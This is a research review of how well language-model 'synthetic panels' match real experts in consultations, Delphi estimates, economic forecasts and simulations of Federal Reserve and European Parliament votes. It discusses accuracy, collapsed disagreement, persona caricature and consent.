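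Consult seems to sort about as well as people do, although the government's headline comparison overstates its performance. The tool agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time, but matching either of two groups is easier than matching one. On a fairer measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrongly added themes, Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, which scored 0.74 against each other.

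A larger check by the Incubator for AI, the government team that built Consult, had similar results (*Consult Evaluation*, 2025). In it, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a consultation on disability benefits. They left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of the responses in the main phase. But they saw its suggestions before deciding, which may have made them more likely to agree.

The Department for Transport estimates that a medium-sized consultation, with about 15,000 responses, costs £80,000 to £100,000, and that sorting the responses with its own tool saves 50% to 70% of that. These estimates are rough, and people still have to check the tool's work. In blind tests, the tool on its own found only about three-quarters of the themes that human analysts had found.

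On those figures, a consultation with AI sorting would still cost between £24,000 and £50,000. A synthetic panel can't save all of that, because some of it pays for designing the questions, managing the project and writing the report, which a synthetic panel also needs. To save the rest, the department would have to give up hearing from 15,000 people.

The savings are smaller for expert panels, where much of the cost is the experts' own time. In Gordon's online version, Real Time Delphi, panellists see the group's average and everyone's reasons as soon as they answer, and can change their answers at any time. This removes the wait between rounds, but the experts still have to be paid. Using five experts, the fewest that Rowe and Wright recommend, would cut the fees in the earlier example from $60,000 to $15,000. The cost argument for simulation is strongest for organisations that can't afford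 even a five-person panel, or that need hundreds of separate estimates.

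## How close do synthetic panels come to real experts' estimates and disagreements?

Synthetic panels often produce estimates close to those of real experts, but their members disagree with one another far less than real experts do. Nearly all the evidence comes from questions with numerical answers, such as next year's inflation or the chance that a cyberattack succeeds. Researchers have hardly begun to test whether synthetic panels recommend the same policies as real ones.

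### Estimates with known answers

Expert panels mostly estimate things that nobody can observe, so it is hard to tell whether a simulated panel's estimates are accurate. If a panel estimates a 30% chance that a ransomware attack on a regional hospital will succeed, and the next attack succeeds, the true chance could still have been 10% or 60%.

Lorenz and Fritz could not check their simulated Delphi panels' estimates directly, so they tested whether the panels were accurate on similar questions with known answers and whether estimates improved when the panels received more relevant evidence. A panel that fails either test is unreliable, but passing both doesn't rule out that it might still be wrong about the questions nobody can check.

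The known answers came from three public tests of how well AI systems find, exploit or repair security flaws in software. One of them, Cybench, consists of 40 hacking challenges, and 20 AI systems have published success rates on it. For each system, Lorenz and Fritz hid its rate, gave the panel the other 19 rates with a description of each system, and asked for the missing figure. Five personas, including a malware analyst, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer, each gave one estimate, and the panel's answer was the average.

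Estimates from panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated closely with the true rates, at 0.91 to 0.98 across the three tests, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. They were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 points for guessing the average of the other systems' results.

The models' memory of the results explains little of this accuracy. Cybench came out before either model's training data ended, so both could have seen some of the results. But when Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to recall the success rates without any other information, the average error was 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1. On Cybench results published after the training data ended, the panels' errors were 5.3 and 6.7 points, only slightly larger than on the whole set.

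The panels' correlations of at least 0.95 on BountyBench are less impressive because the test covers three kinds of task, and AI systems repair flaws much more often than they detect them. Someone who knew only the average for each kind of task would already reach a correlation of 0.79. Within a single kind of task, the panels' correlation drops to about 0.71. The other two tests don't have this problem because they have a single rate for each system.

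The simulated experts were also worse at judging their own uncertainty. Each gave a range of plausible values along with its estimate, but the true value fell inside that range in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test.

All these results come from a single round of answers with no discussion. They show that the base models can estimate this kind of quantity from a good briefing, but not whether the Delphi procedure adds anything.

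### Estimates from real experts

Lorenz and Fritz also used simulated panels to repeat three studies in which real experts had given estimates. This time the panels answered in two rounds, with a simulated mediator summarising the first-round answers.

In one of the original studies, Malcolm Murray and colleagues asked two panels of cybersecurity experts how likely an attacker would be to develop working malware with help from an AI model. The researchers told the experts that the chance of success without AI was 25% and described five models of increasing ability, each defined by the hardest hacking challenge it could solve. Both the real and the simulated panels estimated higher chances for more capable models. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human panel by an average of 5.0 percentage points. The run cost $1.69 and took five minutes.

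The two human panels were 16.6 points apart. GPT-5.1 was closer to the first panel than the second panel was, but it must have been at least 11.6 points from the second, because otherwise the two human panels would have been closer together. Nobody knows which human panel was right. Opus 4.1 was 12.8 points from the first panel and estimated higher risks, while the second panel estimated lower risks than the first. A government that consulted only one of the four panels would have received a noticeably different answer depending on which it chose.

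Steve Barrett and colleagues asked nine experts how AI would change ten quantities in a ransomware scenario. The simulated panels came close to the human medians on probabilities but not on counts. The table shows the final medians for the most capable AI in the study.

| Quantity | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
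| Attempts per attacker | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

A police force planning for 175 attackers would need a very different budget from one planning for 27. The written reasons don't explain the gap, because both simulated panels mentioned the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market. Lorenz and Fritz sorted 1,862 written reasons from the human and simulated experts into 11 kinds of argument. The kinds an expert used explained less than 2% of the variation in estimates beyond what the panel and the question already explained. This weakens one of the main attractions of synthetic panels, their complete written record, because an official can read every reason the model gave and still not learn why it arrived at 175 instead of 27.

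In the third study, on ice sheets, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues collected estimates from 22 specialists. For 2050 under high warming, the specialists' median was 120 millimetres of sea-level rise from melting ice, while the medians of both simulated panels were about 65 millimetres. For 2300, GPT-5.1's median was still about half the human one, while Opus 4.1's was much closer, and the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. The study appeared in 2019 and could have been in both models' training data, so these gaps are not simply due to missing information.

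The rerun with newer observations lowered GPT-5.1's medians by another 11% to 28%, putting them further below the human figures from 2019. The human experts might also have lowered their estimates after seeing the new data. Lorenz and Fritz claim only that the procedure can take new evidence into account, not that the size of the change is right.

### Why checkable questions are only partial evidence

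In all three studies, the simulated panels' answers were close to the human panels' when the answer was near a known starting point, such as the success rate without AI, and differed more as the questions required more extrapolation. The questions with checkable answers required very little extrapolation. For example, a panel that knows how 19 AI systems performed on Cybench can place the twentieth among them, but a panel asked about ice sheet melt has no similar set of known outcomes to compare with.

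The same problem may also affect the checkable tests. On CyberGym, the largest of the three, the estimates were furthest off when the hidden system had outperformed every system in the briefing. A government is most likely to need a panel for cases like that, where the future may fall outside past experience. Good results on the checkable questions show that a panel can handle the easier task, but they are much weaker evidence that it can handle the harder one.

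Agreement with real experts is also weaker evidence than it seems, because language models learn from text that includes those experts' papers and reports. If a simulated glaciologist and a real one give the same figure, they may have reached it from the same literature, including its mistakes. Two real glaciologists may have read the same papers, but each may also have done fieldwork or run models that the other hasn't. Lorenz and Fritz treat agreement only as supporting evidence, and they don't automatically count disagreement as a failure, because the experts could be wrong.

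### 2,368 simulated economists

Economic forecasts are a better test than ice-sheet estimates because they can be checked against outcomes within a few years. The European Central Bank has surveyed professional forecasters about the euro area every quarter since 1999. *Prompting for Policy* (Iadisernia and Camassa, 2025), a Bank of Italy study, repeated 50 rounds of this survey, from early 2013 to mid-2025, with simulated forecasters.

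The simulated forecasters were based on 2,368 personas from a public collection of about 370 million. These personas dealt with European monetary policy but expressed no opinions on it. GPT-4o played every persona in every round. Each prompt gave the date, the latest economic data, the bank's most recent policy statement and the human panel's median forecasts from the previous round. The simulated forecasters predicted inflation, core inflation (which leaves out volatile prices such as energy and food), economic growth and unemployment for the current year, the next two years and the longer term.

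The two panels were about equally accurate. Iadisernia and Camassa compared the average errors of the panels' median forecasts for 2013 to 2023 across 16 combinations of variable and horizon. In 15 of them, the errors were within 0.1 percentage points of each other. The exception was growth two years ahead, where the simulated panel's error was 0.6 points and the human panel's was 0.9. Accuracy was also broadly similar in the six rounds from 2024 onwards, after GPT-4o's training data ended, although six rounds are too few to conclude much.

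The personas' forecasts varied much less than those of the human forecasters. In a typical round, the standard deviation of current-year inflation forecasts was 0.030 points among the personas and 0.164 among the humans. On most questions, the middle half of the personas, more than 1,000 simulated economists, usually gave exactly the same number.

The table compares the typical spread within each panel with the average error of its median, all in percentage points. The errors are for 2013 to 2023.

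| Forecast | Spread, simulated | Spread, human | Error, simulated | Error, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, current year | 0.030 | 0.164 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Inflation, next year | 0.041 | 0.243 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Growth, next year | 0.048 | 0.257 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unemployment, long term | 0.024 | 0.582 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For inflation in the current year, the spread among the human forecasters was a fair guide to the size of their errors. The spread among the personas was only about a seventh of their typical error. An official who saw 2,368 forecasts so close together would probably conclude that the answer was nearly certain.

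The spread of human forecasts isn't always a good guide to their error either. For inflation in the following year, the human panel's error was about four times its spread, partly because few forecasters expected prices to rise as they did in 2021 and 2022. But the simulated panel's error was more than 20 times its spread.

### Where the accuracy comes from

The simulated forecasters' prompts included the human panel's latest medians, an advantage they would lose if they replaced the survey. *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Hansen, Horton and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this kind of help matters. It simulated the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's equivalent American survey, mainly with GPT-4o mini. The synthetic panel was often more accurate than the human one, especially for forecasts several quarters ahead.

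Hansen and colleagues then removed parts of the prompt. The errors rose slightly without the personas, a lot without up-to-date economic data, and most without the previous human medians. They argue that the model does well because it extracts information from past human forecasts that the economic data don't contain, such as a forecaster's private insight or feel for the economy.

If that is right, a central bank couldn't save money by replacing its survey with a simulation. The first synthetic round would still have human medians to draw on, but the second would have only the output of the first. A synthetic panel could still supplement the survey by providing estimates between human rounds or answering questions the survey doesn't ask.

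### Do the personas matter?

Hansen and colleagues found that personas helped a little, while Iadisernia and Camassa, in a Bank of Italy study, found no measurable benefit. When Iadisernia and Camassa left out the persona and asked GPT-4o for 100 forecasts per round, the average error changed by 0.01 percentage points. If personas made no difference, a change at least this large would still occur by chance about 31% of the time (p = 0.31).

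The two studies also had different results on spread. Hansen and colleagues report that their synthetic panel reproduced the spread of the human one. The personas may partly explain the difference. Hansen and colleagues based theirs on actual survey participants' degrees, job titles, employers and locations, whereas the Bank of Italy's personas were general descriptions of research interests. GPT-4o mini is also a smaller model than GPT-4o, and its answers may vary more by chance. Chance variation can make a synthetic panel's spread look realistic without reflecting real disagreement among economists.

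GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini date from 2024, and models have improved greatly since then. Lorenz and Fritz's results are for the more recent GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, which newer models have also overtaken. On the ransomware questions, changing only the persona moved first-round estimates by an average of 2.4 points, while changing only the model moved them by 4.8. After the panels discussed their answers, the persona made a difference of only 0.5 points, compared with 4.4 for the model.

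Replacing the five security specialist personas with five identical personas, each a generally skilled forecaster, moved the estimates on the malware questions by 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 points for Opus 4.1, far less than the 16.6 points between the two human panels. On the evidence so far, personas change estimates a little, and the choice of base model changes them more. Yet an organisation that commissions a synthetic panel is likely to spend its time on the personas, because choosing them resembles choosing experts.

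### How many opinions does a panel contain?

A large panel is useful because its members make different mistakes, and averaging their answers partly cancels these out. Adding more members doesn't remove the mistakes they share.

Statisticians can express this as a number of independent opinions. Suppose a panel has n members whose errors have no overall bias and the same variance (the square of the standard deviation), σ², and suppose the correlation between any two members' errors is r. The variance of the panel's average is then

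σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the members were completely independent, r would be 0 and the variance would be σ²/n. The real panel is therefore as good as a smaller panel of independent members, whose size is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Fifty personas whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.9), or about 1.1, independent opinions. An official who asks all 50 therefore learns little more than from asking one. The table gives the equivalent number for panels of different sizes.

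| Panel members | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 2,368 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Adding members soon stops helping, because the panel can never be worth more than 1/r independent opinions. Adding a second base model can help more. Suppose 25 of the 50 personas run on a different model, and errors on different models have a correlation of only 0.5. The panel is then worth about 1.4 independent opinions, which is still small but more than any number of personas on a single model could reach.

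The Bank of Italy's figures allow a rough estimate of r, the correlation between panelists' errors, for current-year inflation. If the typical error of the panel's median measures the error all panelists share, and the spread of their forecasts measures the errors that differ, r is about 0.99 for the personas and 0.7 for the human forecasters. At those values, the 2,368 personas are equivalent to almost exactly one independent opinion, and the roughly 56 humans in a typical round are equivalent to about one and a half.

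The human figure is low because some events surprise everybody. No selection of economists would have cancelled out the effect of a war on energy prices. Human forecasters' greater variety therefore adds little to the accuracy of their median on this question, which helps to explain how a panel with almost no variety could match it. Human disagreement is more useful as a warning that the median may be wrong, and a panel whose members nearly all give the same number can't provide that warning.

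### What discussion does to disagreement

Experts' estimates in a Delphi panel are supposed to converge, but in simulated panels they may do so for bad reasons, as the ambiguous ransomware question shows. The experts' worksheet said that 30% of victims pay a ransom, and that those who pay do so at an average of $550,000. Barrett and colleagues wanted estimates of the average payment among victims who pay, under different levels of AI. In both simulated panels, four of the five experts instead started from $165,000, the product of the two figures. The other expert in each panel correctly started from $550,000.

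After the first round, the mediator on the Opus 4.1 panel reported an average of $254,000 for the least capable AI and noted that one expert's estimate was much higher. That expert called itself an outlier in its written reasons and cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000. The discussion brought the panel closer to agreement but made it less accurate. On the GPT-5.1 panel, the expert with the correct reading kept its answer and explained that the others had probably confused two quantities.

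Real people also give way to a majority, and the human experts in the study moved towards one another, but they kept more of their differences than Opus 4.1's panel did. On Lorenz and Fritz's measure of spread within a panel, the spread among the human experts fell from 0.73 to 0.55 between rounds, while the spread in Opus 4.1's panel fell from 0.49 to 0.19. GPT-5.1's panel had little disagreement from the start, with a spread of 0.10.

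Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the spread in the first round and the gap between base models are better signs of uncertainty than the spread at the end. However, the first-round spread tends to show which questions are most uncertain, but not how uncertain they are.

### AI forecasters have caught up with professionals

AI systems have become much better at predicting real events since 2025. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots on Metaculus, a forecasting competition website. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points.

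Other contests show the same trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But the best individual people are still hard to beat, and professionals took the top four places in Wilson's summer ranking.

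These results remove the objection that language models can't make good forecasts, but they don't show that panels of personas are a good way to get them. The successful bots read the news, gather data and work out how often similar events have happened before, without needing to pretend to be an energy economist. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a human forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, reports that one system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a question. Simulated panels like the Bank of Italy's had only the briefing and whatever the model had learned in training.

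A bigger team of bots isn't necessarily better. Wilson found that the ten best bots almost tied with the professionals, but a team of all 274 lost to them by 12.08 points. Some makers of the best systems add variety by having models from several companies research different parts of a question and debate the answer, Hindustan Times reports. This fits Lorenz and Fritz's finding that changing the model matters more than changing the persona.

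Forecasting contests also leave out much of what advisers do. The questions are already written, and events settle the answers within months. A minister who asks what to do about falling school attendance first needs someone to work out which questions to ask, and then which answers matter. *Telling the Future* points out that even with accurate forecasts, the main challenge may be working out how to use them.

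### From an estimate to a recommendation

Even a perfectly accurate panel wouldn't settle what a government should do. Suppose a farming ministry can afford either a fertiliser subsidy or better rural roads. A panel correctly estimates that the subsidy would raise average farm incomes by 8% and the roads by 6%, but that most of the subsidy would go to large farms while the roads would mainly help the poorest. Two advisers could accept all these estimates and still disagree, because one who cares most about average income would choose the subsidy and one who cares most about poverty would choose the roads.

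Tests of synthetic panels have so far covered only numerical estimates. A panel that matches real experts' estimates of the subsidy's effects could still recommend a different policy if the model weighs average income against poverty differently. It could also get the effects wrong and match the experts' recommendation by luck. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to collect the estimates, the weights and the recommendation separately from both panels.

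In *AI and the experts*, Alia, Anderson and colleagues (2026) plan to compare farm policy recommendations from Google's Gemini Pro with those of experts who use a policy analysis tool, looking at where the two differ in their priorities and choice of policies. Their conference abstract gives no results. They expect local experts to know better than the model what a particular decision-maker wants and what will go wrong when officials try to carry out a policy, but also to have weaknesses, including a reluctance to give unpopular advice.

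The plan also includes comparing the recommendations with what governments eventually decided, and with who gained and who lost. The second comparison is essential because governments can make bad decisions. An adviser who recommended the UK's probation reform in 2014 would have matched the government's decision, even though the reform failed.

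## Can a model speak faithfully for a particular expert or school of thought?

A synthetic panel can produce a good average estimate even if none of its members resembles a real person. But some designers create personas to represent a school of thought or a particular person. For example, one persona may be a monetarist, an economist who thinks that growth in the money supply drives inflation, and another may be a specific central banker. An official who reads their advice will assume that a real monetarist, or the real banker, would say much the same.

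A model that speaks for a committee member or politician can be checked against that person's votes. Most experts' advice never comes to a vote, so they leave no record that could test the model. Much of the research concerns the Federal Open Market Committee, the part of the Federal Reserve that sets US interest rates at eight scheduled meetings a year. Its 12 voting members are seven governors and five presidents of regional Federal Reserve banks. Hawks on the committee lean towards higher rates to hold down inflation, and doves lean towards lower rates to protect jobs.

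### Four ways to build a persona

The quickest way to make a model speak for a school of thought is to give it a label. In *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025), each simulated committee member is assigned a belief such as "hawkish" or "dovish", and the model generates the rest of the member's views. Hou, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FedSight AI*, used slightly more detailed labels. They grouped past members by traits such as hawkishness, region and concern with jobs or inflation. This gave them three types (regional pragmatists, academic balancers and central policymakers), none of which is a copy of an individual member.

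Researchers can give a model a written profile of the person it is meant to speak for. *MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4o mini the education, career, personality and policy stance of members of the 2018 Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC). *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) gave GPT-4o each member's biography, policy leanings and recent speeches, along with the latest economic data. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) used profiles of 710 politicians, written either as a list of attributes such as age, country and party or as a summary of the person's Wikipedia article.

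A retrieved record also gives the model some of the person's own words. For *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, Helm and Dassori (2026) collected speeches, testimony, press conferences and meeting transcripts from 17 of the 19 governors and regional presidents, and split them into 24,333 short statements of opinion. For each question, their software finds the member's most relevant statements and adds as many as five to the prompt.

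The fourth method changes the model itself by training it on the record. Seok and colleagues mention an early attempt to do this for US Supreme Court justices and blame its disappointing results on the weaker language models of the time. The simulations discussed here use the first three methods.

Helm and Dassori measured how much a record adds to a biography. They put the same 30 questions to all 17 personas and trained a simple program to guess whose answer was whose. When the personas had only a biography, the program was right 13% of the time, compared with 6% for random guessing, and for five members it did worse than chance. When the personas also had three retrieved statements, it was right 48% of the time.

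In a second test, the personas completed real statements from their opening words, and another program tried to tell the completions from the originals. On a scale from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (always detectable), personas with only a biography scored about 0.5, and those with three statements scored 0.23. Two samples of a member's own statements, compared with each other, scored 0.15. A short biography therefore captures little of an individual, and even a few real statements help a lot. But both tests measure whether a persona sounds like the member, which it can do without correctly predicting what the member would think about a new question.

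### How well do they predict votes?

The table compares each simulation with a simple rule that uses no personas. The Federal Reserve scores are the share of meetings at which the simulation correctly predicted a rise, a cut or no change. Hou and colleagues also required the simulation to get the size of the change right. The Parliament score is a weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises a simulation that misses the less common kinds of vote.

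| Simulation | What it predicted | Score | Simple rule | Could the model have seen the outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seok and colleagues | 8 meetings, 2018 | 75% | 50% (always "no change") | Probably |
| Hou and colleagues | 16 meetings, 2023–2024 | 93.75% | 56.25% (always "no change") | Yes, for the first 6 |
| Kazinnik and Sinclair | 218 meetings, 2000–2026 | 90.8% | 66.1% (always "no change") | Yes, for 196 |
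| Helm and Dassori | 32 meetings, 2022–2025 | 69% | 47% (always "no change"), 78% (repeat the last decision) | Yes, up to late 2023 |
| Kreutner and colleagues | 27,770 individual votes, 2024 | 0.793 | 0.666 (always "for") | Unlikely |

MiniFed's score is the least informative. In 2018 the committee alternated between no change and a rise, so anyone who noticed the pattern could have predicted the decision at every meeting after the first. The sample profile of chair Jerome Powell for May 2018 includes the instruction "Keep interest rates unchanged", which is what the committee decided. GPT-4o mini could also answer a question about car dealers in Cleveland from a 2018 Federal Reserve report. Seok and colleagues responded by telling it to forget the meeting, but a prompt can't remove what a model learned in training.

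MiniFed also can't show whether a persona resembles one member more than another, because the real members voted the same way at every meeting. Excluding Janet Yellen, who voted only once, the personas matched their members' votes between 37.5% and 87.5% of the time, while a persona that copied the committee would have scored 100%. The simulation has William Dudley voting at four meetings after he retired in June 2018.

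FedSight AI predicted the right direction at all 16 meetings, and the exact change at 15 of them, without portraying any real member. Its agents had the odds that financial markets gave to each outcome, and a trader could have used the same odds without any personas. Hou and colleagues compared the system with statistical models and MiniFed, but not with simply picking the outcome the market considered most likely. GPT-4o's training data runs to October 2023, so it could also have included the first six meetings and all four rate rises. Hou and colleagues argue that the gains come from reasoning over current data, because the agents beat models that rely on memory alone. That comparison gives their argument some support, but 16 meetings are too few to settle the question.

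Kazinnik and Sinclair have the best evidence that a simulation's accuracy doesn't come from the model's memory of the outcomes. When asked directly, GPT-4o could recall the decision at 97.2% of the meetings they simulated. Yet the simulation's average error was 0.08 percentage points for meetings before the end of the model's training data and 0.09 for meetings after it. Nine of the ten largest errors came at meetings whose decisions the model recalled correctly.

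Their simulation starts each meeting from the actual previous rate and policy statement, which makes the task easier. Commenting on an earlier draft in *Discussion of FOMC in Silico*, the European Central Bank economist Holm-Hadulla (2026) notes that accuracy is much lower in a test without this information. The first two live forecasts, recorded on 10 April 2026, wrongly predicted a rate cut in April and a rise in June. The committee left the rate unchanged at both meetings. A corrected version gets both right, but its forecasts were made after the outcomes were known.

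Helm and Dassori measure how hawkish their personas' answers are and average the results into an index. The index predicted two of seven changes in the committee's direction, which the rule of repeating the last decision always misses, but it predicted none of the six cuts. For decisions made after the model's training data ended, the index did no better than always predicting no change. When Helm and Dassori asked the personas to vote directly instead, accuracy fell to 53%. An index built from the chair's persona alone scored 69%, the same as the index built from all 17.

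The European Parliament is a better test of individuals, because its members often vote differently from one another. Llama 3, the best of the four models, finished its training before the first of the 47 votes in January 2024, according to its developer, though its training data could still have included similar earlier proposals. With a smaller version of Llama, a politician's name alone scored 0.681, barely above the simple rule. Adding the national party raised the score to 0.722, and adding everything else raised it only to 0.728, so most of the gain came from knowing the party. Party helps predict politicians' votes because parties tell their members how to vote, but monetarists don't receive instructions like these from their school of thought.

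### The right vote for the wrong reasons

An earlier draft of the Federal Reserve simulation, *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2025), covers the July 2025 meeting. The simulated committee agreed unanimously on a rate inside the existing range. The real committee left the range unchanged, but Michelle Bowman and Christopher Waller voted for a cut (Federal Reserve, 2025).

The simulated Waller preferred the lowest rate on the panel, so the model had his general leaning right. But in one run he warned that letting inflation "spiral further" could bring instability, whereas the real Waller was more concerned about a weakening labour market. investingLive's *Fed's Waller and Bowman comment on their dissent* (2025) reports that he thought tariffs raise prices only once, that policymakers should look past this while inflation expectations stay steady, and that waiting to cut rates could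 risk a sudden weakening of the labour market. *Statement by Vice Chair for Supervision Michelle W. Bowman* (2025) also cites slower growth and a less dynamic labour market.

In another scenario, the simulated Waller did vote against the majority, in 88% of runs. Kazinnik and Sinclair got that result by adding political pressure for lower rates and giving Waller, a possible next chair, a career reason to go along with it. Nobody can prove what moved the real Waller, but if inflation expectations started to rise, his published reasons should lead him to stop asking for cuts, while a simulation driven by career incentives would keep asking. Officials usually consult a simulated expert about questions the real one hasn't yet faced, and for those questions, matching the expert's reasons matters more than matching a past vote.

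Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulated Federal Reserve policymakers matched only some of their real counterparts in April 2026. The simulated Stephen Miran wanted a cut, and the simulated Beth Hammack and Lorie Logan leaned towards higher rates, all in line with how the real members voted. But the simulated Neel Kashkari was a dove, and he and the simulated Waller dissented most often across the simulated meetings from April to December, in favour of cuts. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), the real Kashkari joined Hammack and Logan in opposing a statement that leaned towards future cuts. The real Waller voted with the majority, as did Bowman, whose simulated version was among the most hawkish.

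Axios' *Fed holds rates steady amid the most dissents in decades* (2026) calls the dissents surprising, so human observers also had trouble predicting them. Three of the four dissenters accepted the rate and objected only to the wording. A simulated committee that votes on a single number can't express that objection, and Holm-Hadulla points out that many central bank decisions involve communication as well as the rate.

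Kreutner and colleagues found a related problem when they had the model vote as members of the European Parliament. When asked to reason before voting, it sometimes used real details of a politician's life to argue plausibly for a position the politician hadn't taken. The biographical details made the error harder to spot. The researchers also caution that such written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

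### Caricature and dilution

A model can also express its assigned persona inconsistently. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) gave five models personas with a mood, an occupation, a personality or a political stance. The models answered surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, and took part in conversations. The researchers measured how consistently the assigned trait appeared, on a scale where 0 is perfectly consistent and 1 is random. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 0.23 for occupations and 0.40 for political stances. Much of the political inconsistency came from answers that expressed no political view.

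The models also gave their personas traits that nobody had assigned, drawn from stereotypes and from the models' own habits. If a designer writes only "trade union economist", the model has to fill in the economist's temperament and politics, and it will tend to produce the ones people expect, which makes the persona a caricature. Checking that a persona is consistent doesn't rule this out, because a caricature can be perfectly consistent. It may even do well on Helm and Dassori's first test, since exaggerated opinions are easy to recognise.

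Some personas come out too mild. Reusens and colleagues found that models had difficulty playing antagonistic or careless people, and attributed this to a tendency to give socially desirable answers. In the Parliament study, Llama 3 supported 43 of the 47 proposals without a persona, and with personas it still predicted too many votes in favour. It almost never predicted an abstention and was least accurate for far-left and far-right groups.

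Those personas were also the easiest to sway. When Kreutner and colleagues replaced the speeches in the briefing with versions arguing the opposite side, personas from the centrist groups mostly kept their votes, while those from the far left and far right changed theirs much more often. Differences in style between the real and rewritten speeches may explain part of this. Still, a government that adds a radical critic's persona to a panel because the real critic would resist the briefing may find that the persona gives way to it.

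### Why schools are harder than people

A school of thought has no single author or voting record, and its members often disagree about policy even when they share assumptions. Two monetarists can agree that money growth causes inflation but disagree about whether a central bank should follow a fixed rule for money growth. A synthetic monetarist that takes one side misrepresents those on the other, and one that takes a compromise position may express a view that no monetarist has defended.

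Experts also change their positions. Milton Friedman, the best-known monetarist, spent decades arguing that central banks should control the quantity of money, but in 2003 he told the *Financial Times* that using it as a target had not been a success. A panel designer has to decide which of Friedman's views to represent, and a model given only a label, such as his name, will probably reproduce the views that appear most often in its training text.

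Giving recent statements more weight helps only partly. Kazinnik and Sinclair's software does this, but its simulated Kashkari was still a dove in April 2026. The real Kashkari was among the committee's best-known doves before inflation rose in 2021, so the simulation may reflect his old reputation. The simulated Bowman has been less consistent. George Washington University's *Faux Fed, Real Stakes* describes a simulated meeting where she had turned dovish, a notable shift from her past position, but she was a hawk in the April 2026 simulation.

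Much of an expert's judgement never appears in print. An adviser who has worked through a banking crisis may know which reassurances from banks to distrust, but is unlikely to publish that knowledge. The committee releases its transcripts after five years, so the ones Helm and Dassori used end in 2020, and the pair left out media interviews and academic writing. Holm-Hadulla adds that real members form different views partly because they read different things, whereas the simulated members all get the same data and reports.

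Some experts have published very little. Helm and Dassori couldn't build personas for two members, because one had no published record and the only website with the other's speeches blocks automated access. They had 9,855 statements from the chair and only 83 from Jeffrey Schmid, a regional president, yet Schmid's persona was the easiest to recognise, at 93%. A persona can sound distinctive on very little evidence, and an official who reads a fluent answer can't tell whether it is based on 83 statements or 9,855.

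Language widens the gap. Kreutner and colleagues took their biographies from English Wikipedia and used machine translations of speeches in the European Parliament, because the models handled few of the Parliament's languages. They acknowledge that this may have distorted some countries' views. Newer models handle more languages, but they still can't learn from reports that exist only on paper in a ministry's library. A panel on rice farming in Vietnam could include a fluent persona for every American school of agricultural economics but only a vague one for the Vietnamese researchers who know the region.

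### Who could certify a copy, and should the expert agree to it?

A living expert is the best judge of an AI persona modelled on them. A government could put new questions to the expert and the persona separately, then compare their answers and reasons. To test a persona for a school of thought, it would need several members who disagree with one another, and the persona would pass if its answers covered the range of their views and identified who held each one. Colleagues could check a dead economist's persona against the published work, but nobody can say what the economist would have thought of a new problem. Any certificate of faithfulness would apply only to the persona and base model tested, as of the test date.

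A small change in design can alter a copy's answers. Kazinnik and Sinclair describe Kevin Warsh, nominated as Federal Reserve chair in January 2026, as tough on inflation in principle but in favour of interest rate cuts for now. In an earlier version of their system, the answers from Warsh's copy matched those of the doves. With a fuller profile, its answers supported leaving rates unchanged. Warsh could say which was closer to his views, but a central bank chair has good reasons not to reveal them in advance. Other experts may approve a copy because it flatters them, so a government would want their colleagues or critics to check it too.

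Imitating experts without their permission can lead to legal action, as it did for the writing software Grammarly. Its "expert review" tool gave paying users AI-generated feedback "inspired" by living and dead writers and academics, including Stephen King and Steven Pinker. None of them appears to have given permission, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities*. The company withdrew the tool after a backlash, and in March 2026 the journalist Julia Angwin brought a class action. *Grammarly Sued Over AI Feature That Used Real Experts' Names Without Consent* (Ticong, 2026) describes the case as a fight over consent, reputation and the commercial use of identity. FindLaw reports that the complaint alleges the company broke two states' laws by using people's identities commercially, and profited from their names without paying them.

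A ministry that runs a panel for its own use isn't selling anyone's name, so those claims may not apply. The experts could still lose control of their reputations. If an official tells a minister that a well-known professor supports the plan, when the support came only from a simulation of the professor, the professor may never find out and so can't object. Kreutner and colleagues warn that simulations of politicians could spread false accounts of why they voted as they did.

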